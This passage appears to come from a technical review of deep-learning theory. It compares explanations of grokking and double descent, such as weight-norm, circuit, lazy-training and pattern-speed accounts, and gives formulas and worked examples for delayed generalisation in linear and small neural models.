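Prieto and colleagues also attribute the delay itself to the growth of the logits. After memorisation, most of the gradient pointed in the direction that scales up the logits, so little of it improved the solution. When they removed this part of the gradient at every step, the networks generalised quickly, without the long plateau. When they instead made the examples harder to memorise, by encoding each number as 14 random binary digits rather than giving it its own input, training and test accuracy rose together.

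Softmax collapse can't explain every delay, because Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic network and the MNIST network with enlarged weights both used squared error, which involves no softmax. Preventing collapse allows the network to keep learning, but doesn't explain why continued training leads to the general rule.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The circuit and norm accounts are consistent with each other. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the weight norm fell slowly while the circuit formed and faster during cleanup. Efficiency explains why weight decay favours the rule, and the delay formula estimates how long the change takes. Weight decay also helps prevent softmax collapse, since smaller weights keep the logits from growing so large that learning stops. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may also push a network out of lazy training.

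The accounts disagree about whether the weight norm has to fall for a network to grok. The proof in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* requires it to fall, but Kumar and colleagues' network grokked while its norm rose, as did networks that Prieto and colleagues trained without weight decay. Researchers have also held the norm constant and still seen grokking. These cases show that grokking doesn't always require a falling norm, but they don't refute the proof, because it assumes weight decay.

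Accounts of grokking also differ on whether weight decay is necessary. In the simplest norm account, a network that starts with large weights and has no regularisation keeps them and does not generalise. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) instead finds that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, although regularisation can determine whether a network reaches a given test performance. The experiments with plain gradient descent support this finding.

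If the dataset is above the critical size, more training or stronger weight decay should eventually end a long plateau. The delay formula predicts this, but it applies only when the generalising solution has a smaller weight norm than the memorising one. Below the critical size, memorising the data takes a smaller weight norm than learning the rule, so neither more training nor stronger weight decay will help.

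### What has to be present for a plateau to end

The circuit account sets the most demanding conditions for generalisation after a plateau. The data must follow a rule that the network can represent, and there must be enough examples to make learning that rule more efficient than memorising them. Nobody knows how many examples this takes for an ordinary set of photographs or patient records, and there may not be a single critical number. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies, so performance may improve gradually or only in part, without a clean jump.

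If weight decay drives the change to generalisation, its strength roughly determines how long the delay lasts. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, decay alone halves the weights in about 700 steps. With weight decay of 0.01, this takes about 69,000 steps, so a few thousand steps without improvement would be weak evidence that the network can no longer grok.

If lazy training causes the delay, generalisation depends on the features changing. Freezing the representation and training only the readout prevents this, however long training continues. Large initial weights or a large output scale still let the features change, but more slowly.

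Numerical failure is the easiest obstacle to check for. If the cross-entropy loss on most training examples is exactly zero and there is no weight decay, further training under the same settings is unlikely to help. Adding weight decay or using higher precision may let learning resume.

A network can pass most of these checks and still overfit permanently. It may have strong weight decay, changing features and a small but nonzero training loss, yet never generalise because it has too few training examples or because the data contain no rule to learn.

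## Are double descent and grokking one phenomenon?

Power and colleagues thought grokking might be distinct from double descent, for two reasons. In some of their runs, test loss began its second descent tens of thousands of epochs after training loss had become very small, whereas a double-descent peak lies near the interpolation threshold. They also saw no run in which test accuracy got worse before it improved. Other researchers have since argued that one mechanism produces both.

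### Three patterns learned at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, treat a network as a set of patterns, meaning different ways of getting answers right. The probability that a pattern classifies a training example correctly at time t follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

The pattern reaches half of its ceiling γ at time b, and α sets how steeply it rises. A training example counts as correct if at least one pattern gets it right, so with three patterns

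training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The first of the three patterns is a fast heuristic that generalises well. The second is memorisation, which develops a little later and generalises poorly. The third develops slowly and generalises well. Each pattern also has a score g between 0 and 1 for how well it generalises. If the slow pattern fits an example, only its score counts towards test accuracy, on the assumption that training eventually favours it. Otherwise, test accuracy uses the average score of the patterns that fit the example.

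As an illustration, let g be 1 for the heuristic and the slow pattern and 0 for memorisation, and let each pattern reach its ceiling before the next one starts. Memorisation has a ceiling of 1. The heuristic and the slow pattern have ceilings of 0.8 and 0.7 in the double-descent columns, and 0.02 and 1 in the grokking columns.

| Patterns at their ceilings | Double descent: training accuracy | Double descent: test accuracy | Grokking: training accuracy | Grokking: test accuracy |
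|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 80% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Heuristic and memorisation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 1% |
| All three | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

In the double-descent case, memorisation halves test accuracy because it shares every example that the heuristic fits. The slow pattern then takes over on 70% of the examples and leaves accuracy on the rest at 40%, so test accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82%. In the grokking case, the heuristic fits so few examples that memorisation barely lowers test accuracy. The speeds are the same in both cases, so the curves differ only because of the two ceilings.

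The model shows that different learning speeds can produce both curves, but it assumes much of what a theory would have to explain. It has twelve adjustable numbers, four for each pattern, and assumes the preference for the slow pattern without deriving it. It also scores training and test examples by different rules, although, as Davies and colleagues acknowledge, a real network's answer depends only on the input and the weights.

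### An early bump and grokking across model sizes

If grokking follows the same dynamics as double descent, a grokking run should also contain an early heuristic. Davies and colleagues found one in division modulo 97, where the network soon learned that 0 divided by anything is 0. At that point it got 96 test equations right, about as many as the heuristic plus guessing would produce. Half the table is in the test set, so about 48 test equations start with 0, and guessing on the other 4,608 would get about 48 more right.

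Accuracy on those other equations then fell below chance. For any dividend except 0, each divisor gives a different answer, so an answer memorised for one equation is wrong for every other equation with the same dividend. A network that reuses memorised answers therefore does worse than random guessing.

Test accuracy in a grokking run can thus rise, fall and rise again, which weakens one of the two reasons for treating double descent and grokking as distinct. But the early peak is only about 2%, compared with 1% for guessing and nearly 100% at the end of the run, so it is easy to miss unless the accuracy axis is logarithmic.

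Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking would occur across model sizes, as double descent does. They trained transformers of different widths on the same division task for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the size at which the networks could fit the training set, and fell again. Test accuracy approached 100% only in networks well above that size, a pattern they call model-wise grokking.

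The fixed training length may explain the pattern across sizes more simply. If larger networks grok sooner, some will have finished by step 400,000 while medium-sized ones are still on the plateau. The pattern would then be ordinary grokking stopped at different stages, and longer training would shrink it.

### Four regimes of model size and data size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, give a reason model size might matter even with unlimited training. Varma and colleagues describe a critical dataset size, above which a general rule takes a smaller weight norm than memorising the examples. Huang, Hu and colleagues measure how that threshold changes with network size.

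In one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, networks with 64 hidden units reached near-perfect test accuracy with 3,000 training pairs, while networks with 32 needed 4,000. In a separate experiment with random labels, larger networks could memorise more pairs. As a network grows, its critical dataset size therefore falls while its memorisation capacity rises. On a plot of dataset size against model size, these two lines separate four regimes.

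| Regime | Size of the training set | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Above memorisation capacity | Memorises some examples, then may start to learn the rule before fitting the rest |
| Ungrokking | Below capacity and below the critical size | Memorises everything and does not generalise |
| Semi-grokking | Below capacity and close to the critical size | Memorises everything, then generalises partly |
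| Grokking | Below capacity and above the critical size | Memorises everything, then generalises |

Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for a network that loses a rule it has already learned. In the map, the term refers to networks that never learn the rule and remain overfitted.

The map predicts when test performance should get worse and then better as network size increases. With little data, increasing the size takes the network from progression through ungrokking and semi-grokking towards grokking, while with enough data it goes straight from progression to grokking. The experiments matched this prediction. With 2,600 training pairs, test accuracy rose with size, dropped to zero for hidden sizes from 24 to 40, and then partly recovered. With 3,000 pairs, there was a smaller dip between hidden sizes 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 pairs there was none.

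Huang and colleagues then made the rule harder to learn, which should raise the critical dataset size. With 3,000 pairs of (a + b)² modulo 113, the dip became deeper and reached zero at a hidden size of 24. This is better evidence than the first set of curves, because Huang and colleagues predicted the change before running the experiment.

In these experiments, the same networks show double descent when final accuracy is plotted against network size, and grokking in the training curve of one of the larger networks. The labels are all correct, so label noise causes neither effect.

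However, this peak differs from the one in linear regression, where error is highest when the model can only just fit the data, and a well-chosen penalty on the weights removes the peak. In the map, a range of networks fails because memorising the data takes a smaller weight norm than learning the rule. This explanation depends on weight decay, or something similar, to favour smaller norms. Huang and colleagues tested only arithmetic tasks, so the map may not apply to the image classifiers in which double descent is best documented.

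### Memorisation time and generalisation time

Whether a network groks may also depend on whether memorisation or generalisation finishes first. Song and Ye measured how long each takes in small transformers trained on half of a modular division table. They defined memorisation time as the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on the same amount of data with random labels, and generalisation time as the number it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division.

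They fitted formulas to the results for ten prime moduli p from 97 to 139, where P is the number of parameters:

memorisation time = 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

Here f is the information in the training labels divided by the network's capacity, which they estimated at 0.785 bits per parameter. For modulus 97, a network with 100,000 parameters should take about 1,300 epochs to memorise and 290 to generalise, so it learns the rule without a delay. A network with 300,000 parameters should take about 22 epochs to memorise and 85 to generalise, so it should grok. The two times are equal at about 147,000 parameters.

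Across the ten moduli, the size at which the measured times crossed correlated closely with the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.99). Grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than the crossing size.

The capacity to memorise is therefore not enough to produce grokking. By the same estimate, about 39,000 parameters can store all the training labels for modulus 97, but somewhat larger networks still generalised without a delay. On the map of four regimes, such networks fall in the grokking regime if they have enough data, so the map's capacity line does not reliably mark where grokking starts.

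The formulas cross again at several million parameters for modulus 97. Above that size, generalisation should again be faster than memorisation. A larger modulus means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise, so the range of sizes between the two crossings narrows. The range disappears at a modulus of p = 167.89, and for any larger prime, no network of any size should grok consistently.

Song and Ye found five exceptions, at moduli 173, 181 and 191. All three moduli lie within the estimate's 95% interval (148.84 to 193.38), so the exceptions do not contradict the estimate. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tested grokked consistently. This is a weak claim, because a size counts as grokking consistently only if all ten runs show a delay.

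These measurements support the idea that learning speeds determine whether grokking occurs. Under the formula, generalisation time falls roughly in proportion to model size, so the medium-sized networks in the model-wise experiment may have needed more than 400,000 steps to generalise. Song and Ye did not test whether the two times predict a double-descent peak.

### Wrong labels in a grokking task

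In deep networks, epoch-wise double descent has appeared mostly with label noise, which the standard grokking tasks don't have. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) trained networks of different widths to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and found a peak in test error across widths when 20% of the labels were wrong, but not with the original labels. However, the peak across model sizes on CIFAR-100, which *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* also found, appears without added label noise.

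Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks for 200,000 epochs on half of the addition table modulo 113, a task known for grokking, with wrong labels added. As width increased, test error rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then fell. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger widths, as the effective-complexity account of double descent predicts.

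They then looked for the rule inside the trained networks. Each hidden unit responds to the two input numbers in a roughly periodic way, so they kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights. After this filtering, even a network trained with 80% wrong labels, which had answered most test examples incorrectly, reached near-perfect test accuracy. The part they removed still fitted many of the wrong labels but contributed little to correct answers on new examples.

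A network can therefore contain both the rule and the memorised answers, as it does shortly before the jump in a grokking run. If the labels are clean, weight decay can then remove the memorised answers without worsening the training fit, leading to the jump. But the network can't fit wrong labels without memorising them, so in that case the memorised answers remain and keep interfering with the rule.

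One result from these experiments does not fit the pattern model. In the first epochs, the networks learned the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones, and Liu and Lu saw the same in a network trained on handwritten digits. Kubo and colleagues found the opposite in CIFAR-10 networks, which learned only correct labels for about the first 100 epochs. Liu and Lu computed each update from the whole training set, while the CIFAR-10 networks used batches of 512 images. This difference may explain the disagreement, but whatever the cause, networks do not always learn a fast, useful heuristic before they memorise.

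### Weight decay and the starting point

Weight decay often shortens the delay before grokking, but in one ResNet18 experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, a moderate amount eliminated the second descent. This difference would be hard to explain if the two phenomena had identical dynamics. Davies and colleagues speculate that in grokking, weight decay hinders memorisation and so speeds up learning of the general pattern.

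The size of the weights that the late pattern needs probably explains both effects. In the earlier two-feature example of epoch-wise double descent, the slow feature needed a much larger coefficient than the fast one, so a penalty on squared weights falls mainly on the slow feature and can block the second descent. In modular addition with enough data, the general rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorisation, so the same penalty favours the general rule.

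Huang and colleagues found that, on the same task, the weight norm fell when larger networks grokked but rose when very small networks, which could not memorise all the examples, learned the rule. The small networks could lower their training loss further only by learning something general. Weight decay should therefore help late generalisation more in the larger networks than in the smaller ones.

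Test accuracy before the late improvement matters to anyone choosing when to stop training. In a typical double-descent run, accuracy is already good before it deteriorates, so early stopping yields a useful network even if longer training would have produced a slightly better one. In arithmetic grokking, accuracy before the jump is close to chance, so the early checkpoints are almost useless. In the pattern model, this large practical difference comes from a difference in one ceiling.

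### Measures that follow both phenomena

Some researchers look for one quantity that changes in the same way in double descent and grokking. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on training inputs and on test inputs. The two estimates diverge as test error falls beyond the interpolation threshold in double descent, and also when a network groks.

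de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose that networks first fit the data and then compress it, discarding details of the inputs that do not help to predict the answer. They trained transformers on modular division and on the permutation table, without weight decay, and estimated how much information a hidden layer retained about the input. This amount rose at first, and it began to fall at about the time that test error started its second descent.

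The match between these two times is some evidence for a common second phase. The match with the rise in test accuracy is weaker evidence, because the grokking curve and the double-descent curve come from the same answers in the same run. On division, compression also began around the end of fitting. On permutations it began only at about step 100,000, but a second phase need not start as soon as the first ends.

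In *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, Borkar (2025) likewise attributes epoch-wise double descent to gradient dynamics with two time scales. These theories often involve two speeds, but that alone does not establish what is fast and what is slow.

### Separating the representation from the readout

Chou and colleagues match the two speeds to two parts of the network, the representation and the readout. They tracked both during training with four kinds of measures.

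- **Critical dimension.** The representations of each class form a cloud of points. The critical dimension is roughly the number of random directions onto which one can project two such clouds and still separate them with a flat boundary half the time. A smaller number means that the classes are easier to tell apart.
- **Geometry of the clouds.** These measures describe the size and dimension of each cloud, and how far different clouds share the same central direction and the same directions of spread. They help to explain why the critical dimension changes.
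- **Linear probe.** A probe is a new readout, trained on the same examples with strong weight decay while the representation stays fixed. If it is more accurate than the network, the network's own readout is making poor use of the representation.
- **Alignment with the labels.** This compares how similar the examples' representations are with whether the examples share a label. Under simplifying assumptions, it gives the speed at which a readout trained from zero would first improve.

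They applied these measures to modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on three of 40 binary inputs. For each task, they trained a fully connected network and a transformer three times each. They counted grokking as starting when test accuracy passed 5% of its final maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity.

By that point, the critical dimension had fallen by 20–80% of its total drop on training data and 5–50% on test data, so the representation began improving before the network's answers to new examples did. These percentages are measured from the start of training, so they include improvement while the network was still memorising and do not show how much occurred on the plateau.

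The readout adapted faster and fitted the training examples before the representation was good enough for new ones. Between memorisation and the start of grokking, alignment with the labels was much higher on training examples than on test examples, so the readout was learning in a direction that suited the training set. This gap shrank as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, though most of those runs also used more training data and a smaller output scale.

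Chou and colleagues present this as a correction to Kumar and colleagues' account, in which features hardly change at first and then begin to adapt. Their result is evidence against a strict version of that account, in which features stay fixed until the jump, but it is compatible with a looser one in which features change slowly throughout and the readout changes faster. It also agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the circuit for modular addition forms gradually during the plateau.

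### Two cases attributed to the training recipe

Two well-known examples looked different. One was the delayed generalisation that Liu and colleagues produced on MNIST by enlarging the initial weights. When Chou and colleagues repeated it with 1,000 images and initial weights six times the usual size, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved. Training was making the representation worse, and the readout was also overfitting. They conclude that the delay came from this damage and call the case spurious grokking.

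Whether double descent and grokking are one phenomenon matters because there are few examples of grokking outside arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* reported in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

Part of the argument is weak. The network's final test accuracy was about 80%, and Chou and colleagues write that a support vector machine easily reaches nearly 98% on the same task, but they don't cite a source for that figure or give the size of the training set. A score of 98% would be ordinary for a support vector machine trained on all 60,000 MNIST images but surprising for one trained on 1,000. Without a comparison on the same 1,000 images, we can't tell how much of the 18-point gap is due to the recipe and how much to the shortage of data.

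Their control run has a similar problem because it used weights of the usual size but also 10,000 images instead of 1,000. The delay and the signs of damage disappeared, and either change could be responsible. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in a similar MNIST network by reducing its output scale, which suggests that scale is at least part of the cause of the delay. The direct evidence that the representation deteriorates doesn't depend on the support vector machine or the control run.

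The other case was epoch-wise double descent in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with label noise. While test accuracy was falling, the probe's accuracy levelled off, the critical dimension rose and alignment with the correct labels fell. The probe did better than the network's own readout throughout. As test accuracy recovered, alignment with the wrong labels overtook alignment with the correct ones. Without label noise, none of this happened and test accuracy did not dip.

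Chou and colleagues attribute this double descent, too, to a non-standard training recipe. Their measures locate the damage, and the poor readout they find is consistent with Stephenson and Lee's finding that a better readout removes the bump. But the measures do not explain why test accuracy recovers while wrong labels increasingly influence the readout. Real datasets also often contain wrong labels, so these are not always part of the recipe, and a bump they cause is still a problem for the person training the network.

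### Same curve, same dynamics or same cause

Whether the curves look the same depends on what is plotted on each axis. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss fell, rose and fell again, as in epoch-wise double descent. When accuracy is plotted instead, the only resemblance is a bump of about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues note that their U-shaped curves do not conflict with double descent, because the curves show test loss against weight norm, not the number of parameters.

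The case for shared dynamics is stronger if the claim is broad. In both grokking and epoch-wise double descent, a network can learn something late that generalises better than what it learned before. Changing how fast parts of the network learn relative to each other can remove either effect. Heckel and Yilmaz removed a double-descent bump by slowing the readout, and Kumar and colleagues removed a grokking delay by making the features change more. But Chou and colleagues' measurements suggest that the networks' internal dynamics differ. In arithmetic grokking, the representation improved throughout, while in the label-noise run it got worse as test accuracy fell.

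Double descent and grokking probably don't have a single cause. In linear regression, test error can peak as model size increases even when the solution is computed directly from a formula rather than by training, so a theory based on learning speeds cannot explain that peak. A theory based on the interpolation threshold, in turn, does not explain why a network generalises only long after it passes the threshold.

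The difference matters in practice because more clean examples shorten the delay before grokking but can move a network closer to a double-descent peak and raise its test error.

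## Can the same training curve end in different test results?

Two models can have almost the same training accuracy throughout training and still end with very different test accuracy. The clearest examples come from models simple enough that a formula gives their final test accuracy. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob solve such a model, in which one weak feature always gives the right answer and many others are irrelevant.

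### One true feature among many irrelevant ones

Each of the n training examples has a label y, which is +1 or −1. The true feature equals a·y, so its sign always gives the label, and a is its strength. The other d features are random numbers with mean zero and variance one that have nothing to do with the label. A medical dataset with one faint but reliable marker among hundreds of useless measurements would look like this. The model's output is

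f = u·v·(true feature) + w₁z₁ + … + w_d·z_d

where the z's are the irrelevant features, and the sign of f is the predicted label. Training adjusts u, v and the w's to reduce the loss, which is half the mean squared gap between f and y. There may also be weight decay of strength λ. If θ = a·u·v, the true feature contributes θy to the output. A perfect model has θ = 1 and every w equal to zero.

The irrelevant features learn fast. In a finite sample, each is slightly correlated with the labels by chance, and together they can account for a share of about d/n of the squared labels. The true feature learns slowly because the gradient for u is proportional to a·v and the gradient for v to a·u, and these products are small when the feature is weak. Once the irrelevant features have settled, θ changes at the rate

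dθ/dt = 2aθ · [(1 − d/n)(1 − θ) − λ/a]

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The product (1 − d/n)(1 − θ) is the error that the irrelevant features leave for the true feature to correct. Without weight decay, θ follows an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at 1. As θ grows, the irrelevant weights shrink, and their norm is about

‖w‖ = (1 − θ) · √(d/(n − d))

Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

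### A worked example

Suppose there are 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, and θ starts at 0.01. After the fast phase, the model has memorised almost all the examples, and the formula for training accuracy gives Φ(3.03), or 99.9%. The irrelevant weights have a norm of 2.97, so test accuracy is Φ(0.01/2.97), or 50.1%, which is close to chance.

For 95% test accuracy, θ/‖w‖ must reach 1.645, which requires θ to be about 0.83. Without weight decay, the time to get there from a starting value θ₀ is

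t = ln[θ(1 − θ₀)/(θ₀(1 − θ))] / (2a(1 − d/n))

The logarithm is 6.19. With a = 0.01, the denominator is 0.002 and the time is about 3,100, or 6,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. With a = 0.1, the time is about 310.

A weight decay of λ = 0.001 prevents θ from growing at strength a = 0.01 but not at a = 0.1. In the first case, λ/a is 0.1, which cancels all of 1 − d/n. In the second, λ/a is only 0.01, so θ levels off at 0.9 and test accuracy still reaches 99.9%.

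The table adds a case with 500 irrelevant features, more than there are examples. All figures are calculated from the formulas, with 400 examples and θ starting at 0.01.

| Irrelevant features | Strength a | Weight decay | Training accuracy after fast phase | Training loss after fast phase | Time to 95% test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.01 | 0 | 99.9% | About 0.05 | 3,100 | 100% |
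| 360 | 0.1 | 0 | 99.9% | About 0.05 | 310 | 100% |
| 360 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99.9% | About 0.05 | 390 | 99.9% |
| 360 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 99.9% | About 0.05 | Never | About 50% |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100% | Below 0.0001 | Never | 50% |

The formulas are exact only when the dataset is very large and a is much smaller than 1 − d/n, so the times for a = 0.1 are rough. Gning and Dohmatob simulated the model with 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, and reported that the times agreed with the formula at both strengths.

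With 500 irrelevant features, the model can fit all 400 labels without the true feature. No error is then left to make θ grow, and weight decay slowly shrinks it to zero. Without weight decay, θ would stay close to its starting value, and test accuracy would still be about 50%. The exception is when d is only slightly larger than n. Fitting the labels with the irrelevant features then takes very large weights, so weight decay leads the model to make some use of the true feature. By the paper's formula for the final weights, the model does this only if d exceeds n by less than about a·n, which is 4 features at a = 0.01 and 40 at a = 0.1.

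Weight decay delays or prevents generalisation here because the late feature requires large weights. At a = 0.01, u·v has to reach 100 for θ to equal 1. Weight decay can block the second descent in epoch-wise double descent for the same reason.

### What the training loss adds

Training accuracy is nearly the same in all five cases, so it cannot show which will generalise. The training loss distinguishes the last case from the others. With 360 irrelevant features, about a tenth of the squared labels remains unexplained, which leaves a loss of about 0.05, while with 500 almost nothing remains unexplained.

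The loss also changes before test accuracy does. The next table follows the first case, with a = 0.01 and no weight decay.

| Time | θ | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fast phase | 0.01 | 0.049 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.043 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.021 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 91% |
| 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.00005 | 100% |

By time 2,000, the training loss has fallen by more than half, but test accuracy is still only 57%. In the fourth case, where weight decay blocks the true feature, the loss stays near 0.05. A plot of training accuracy alone would show a flat line in both cases.

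However, a remaining loss doesn't prove that there is anything left to learn. If the true feature were missing, the irrelevant ones would still give a training accuracy of 99.9%, with a loss of 0.050 instead of 0.049. This difference is far too small to detect, because the unexplained share of the labels varies by chance between training sets, with a standard deviation of 21% of its mean for these numbers of examples and features. Only the later fall in the loss shows that the model has found something new, because the irrelevant features have already fitted all they can.

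Neural networks often have enough capacity to fit every training label, so their training loss can approach zero whether or not they will generalise. The model with 500 irrelevant features fits every label and never generalises, but other models generalise long after their training loss nears zero.

### Grokking after the training loss reaches zero

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that grokking happens in ridge regression with more features than examples. The labels come from a linear rule without noise, and the model starts from random weights. They split the weights into two parts. Only the part that lies in the directions spanned by the training inputs determines the training loss. The rest affects predictions for new inputs but not for the training examples.

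Gradient descent fits the first part quickly. The training data has no effect on the second part, so only weight decay changes it from its random starting values, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. If weight decay is weak, the training loss therefore gets close to zero long before these random weights shrink enough for the test loss to fall.

For m normally distributed features with variance 1/m and starting weights with variance ν², Xu and colleagues derive bounds on the two times. The training loss falls below a threshold ε for good by step t₁, and the test loss first reaches ε at step t₂, where

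t₁ ≤ n · ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

Here μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX, where X is the data matrix. The default experiment uses n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. For random features of this kind, μ is about 0.47, so the model fits its training set within about 1,500 steps, but the test loss takes at least 12,000 steps to reach the threshold. Halving the weight decay would double that minimum without changing the training figure. Making the variance of the starting weights ten times larger would add about 11,000 steps to the minimum. The times measured in the experiments followed the same trends.

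The threshold in these experiments is very loose. The true coefficients have a norm of 1, so a model that always output zero would have a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. A trained model therefore counts as generalising while it is still much worse than one that always outputs zero. The delay mostly measures how long weight decay takes to remove harmful starting weights, and the end of the delay doesn't show that the model has learned the rule.

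The general theorem allows stricter thresholds, but it guarantees a low final test loss only if the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε². With the constants in the proof, a threshold of 0.01 requires tens of millions of examples for features of this size. For small datasets, the bound on the delay is therefore more informative than the guarantee of low test loss.

Both this model and the one with 500 irrelevant features have a training loss close to zero on the plateau. Weight decay then moves each model towards the solution that balances a close fit against small weights. In this model, that solution has a low test loss under the conditions of the theorem by Xu and colleagues, whereas in the other it relies entirely on irrelevant features. We cannot tell from the training loss which kind of solution a model is approaching.

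### Delays near the interpolation threshold

A linear model can also generalise late without any weight decay. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* analyses linear regression on noiseless labels when every feature may matter, and counts a prediction as correct if its error is small enough. With fewer features than examples, both losses eventually reach zero, but the test loss takes longer. For a strict accuracy threshold, the delay is approximately

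delay ≈ ln[1/(1 − √(d/n))] / (2η(1 − √(d/n))²)

With a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 720 steps when d/n is 0.5, 56,000 when it is 0.9 and over 10 million when it is 0.99. The number of steps grows because the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, as at the double-descent peak in linear regression, and gradient descent corrects errors in those directions slowly. At d/n = 0.9, the test loss late in training is about 380 times the training loss.

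With more features (d) than examples (n), the training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss levels off at a fraction 1 − n/d of its starting value, which is 9% at d/n = 1.1. This is hard to see from the training loss, which late in training shrinks only about 10% more slowly at d/n = 1.1 than at 0.9.

Irrelevant inputs can lengthen the delay in other models too. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* describes a way to add them to the examples and reports that they can widen the gap between training and test accuracy.

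In classification, the critical ratio can be different. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai's *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) studies two classes that lie on opposite sides of zero along one axis, with random noise in d other directions. A linear classifier can always separate the training examples along the true axis, so its training accuracy reaches 100%. Its test accuracy depends on whether the noise alone could also separate the training examples. For large samples of n examples, separation by noise is almost certain if d is more than n/2 and almost impossible if d is less.

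If the noise can separate the training examples, the classifier keeps increasing its weights in the noise directions, and its test accuracy settles below 100%. If it can't, those weights stop growing while the weight on the true axis continues to rise, and test accuracy approaches 100%. Just below n/2, the classifier can look for an arbitrarily long time as though it will overfit permanently. The outcome can't be read from the training loss here either, because the training examples are separable in both cases and so, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the loss shrinks like 1/t in both.

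Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens close to such a critical point. Their model supports this, but delays also occur far from one. The ridge regression experiments had ten times as many features as examples, and the delay came from weight decay acting slowly on the starting weights.

*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports another exception, which occurs when there is a clear gap between the classes. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these than the other, the imbalance pushes the boundary away from its best position. This shift equals the bias, a constant added to the output, divided by the norm of the weights. The bias settles at a fixed value while the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the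 boundary returns extremely slowly. From then on, halving the remaining shift requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The delay depends on which examples lie near the boundary, and it requires neither weight decay nor a critical ratio of features to examples.

### Different solutions with zero training error

When there are more features than examples, exact fits to the same training set can have very different test errors. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, prove this for noiseless linear regression in which only a small share of the true coefficients are nonzero. They construct a family of penalties, controlled by one number κ, that favour either a few large coefficients or many small ones of similar size. For very large problems, fitting with these penalties exactly recovers the true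 coefficients when κ is below 1. When κ is above 1, the error in the estimated coefficients is as large as if the estimates were all zero. The training error goes to zero in both cases.

The result concerns the choice of penalty, not the length of training. But a network's starting weights can have a similar effect to a penalty, because they influence which of the many exact fits gradient descent reaches. Kur and colleagues tested this in two-layer networks that compute linear functions but train nonlinearly. With smaller starting weights, which favour solutions with few nonzero coefficients, the last small reduction in training error brought a larger improvement on new data.

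Whether that last reduction in training error helps also depends on label noise. With a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients, noiseless labels and just enough examples, the test error can fall far more than the training error as the fit becomes exact. With noisy labels, the same penalty gives a higher test error at an exact fit than slightly short of one. With a penalty on squared coefficients, fitting noisy labels exactly always makes the test error worse. For penalties between these two, an exact fit can help even with noise if few enough coefficients are nonzero and there are many more features than examples.

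The scale of the features can also affect the test error. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fit curves with polynomials and change how strongly the scaling favours low degrees. The scaling changes the test error when there are more coefficients than examples, even though every fit passes through all the training points. It has no effect when there are fewer coefficients than examples, because only one set of predictions fits best.

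### What one needs to know besides the curve

In these models, the outcome depends on signal strength, label noise, weight decay, and the ratio of examples to features. The starting weights and the type of penalty can also affect it.

The practitioner sets the weight decay and knows the number of examples. The number of features is easy to count in a linear model but not in a deep network. The ratio of features to examples has a large effect. In the first worked example, with a = 0.01 and no weight decay, reducing the irrelevant features from 360 to 200 would cut the time to 95% test accuracy from 3,100 to about 510. The irrelevant features would then fit only 85% of the training labels in the fast phase, so the curve would no longer look like memorisation followed by a plateau.

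Noise mostly affects how good the final model can be. In linear regression, it adds a constant to the test loss, which can make a strict accuracy target unreachable. It doesn't necessarily change the timing much. In ridge regression, Xu and colleagues found that different noise levels had little effect on the delay.

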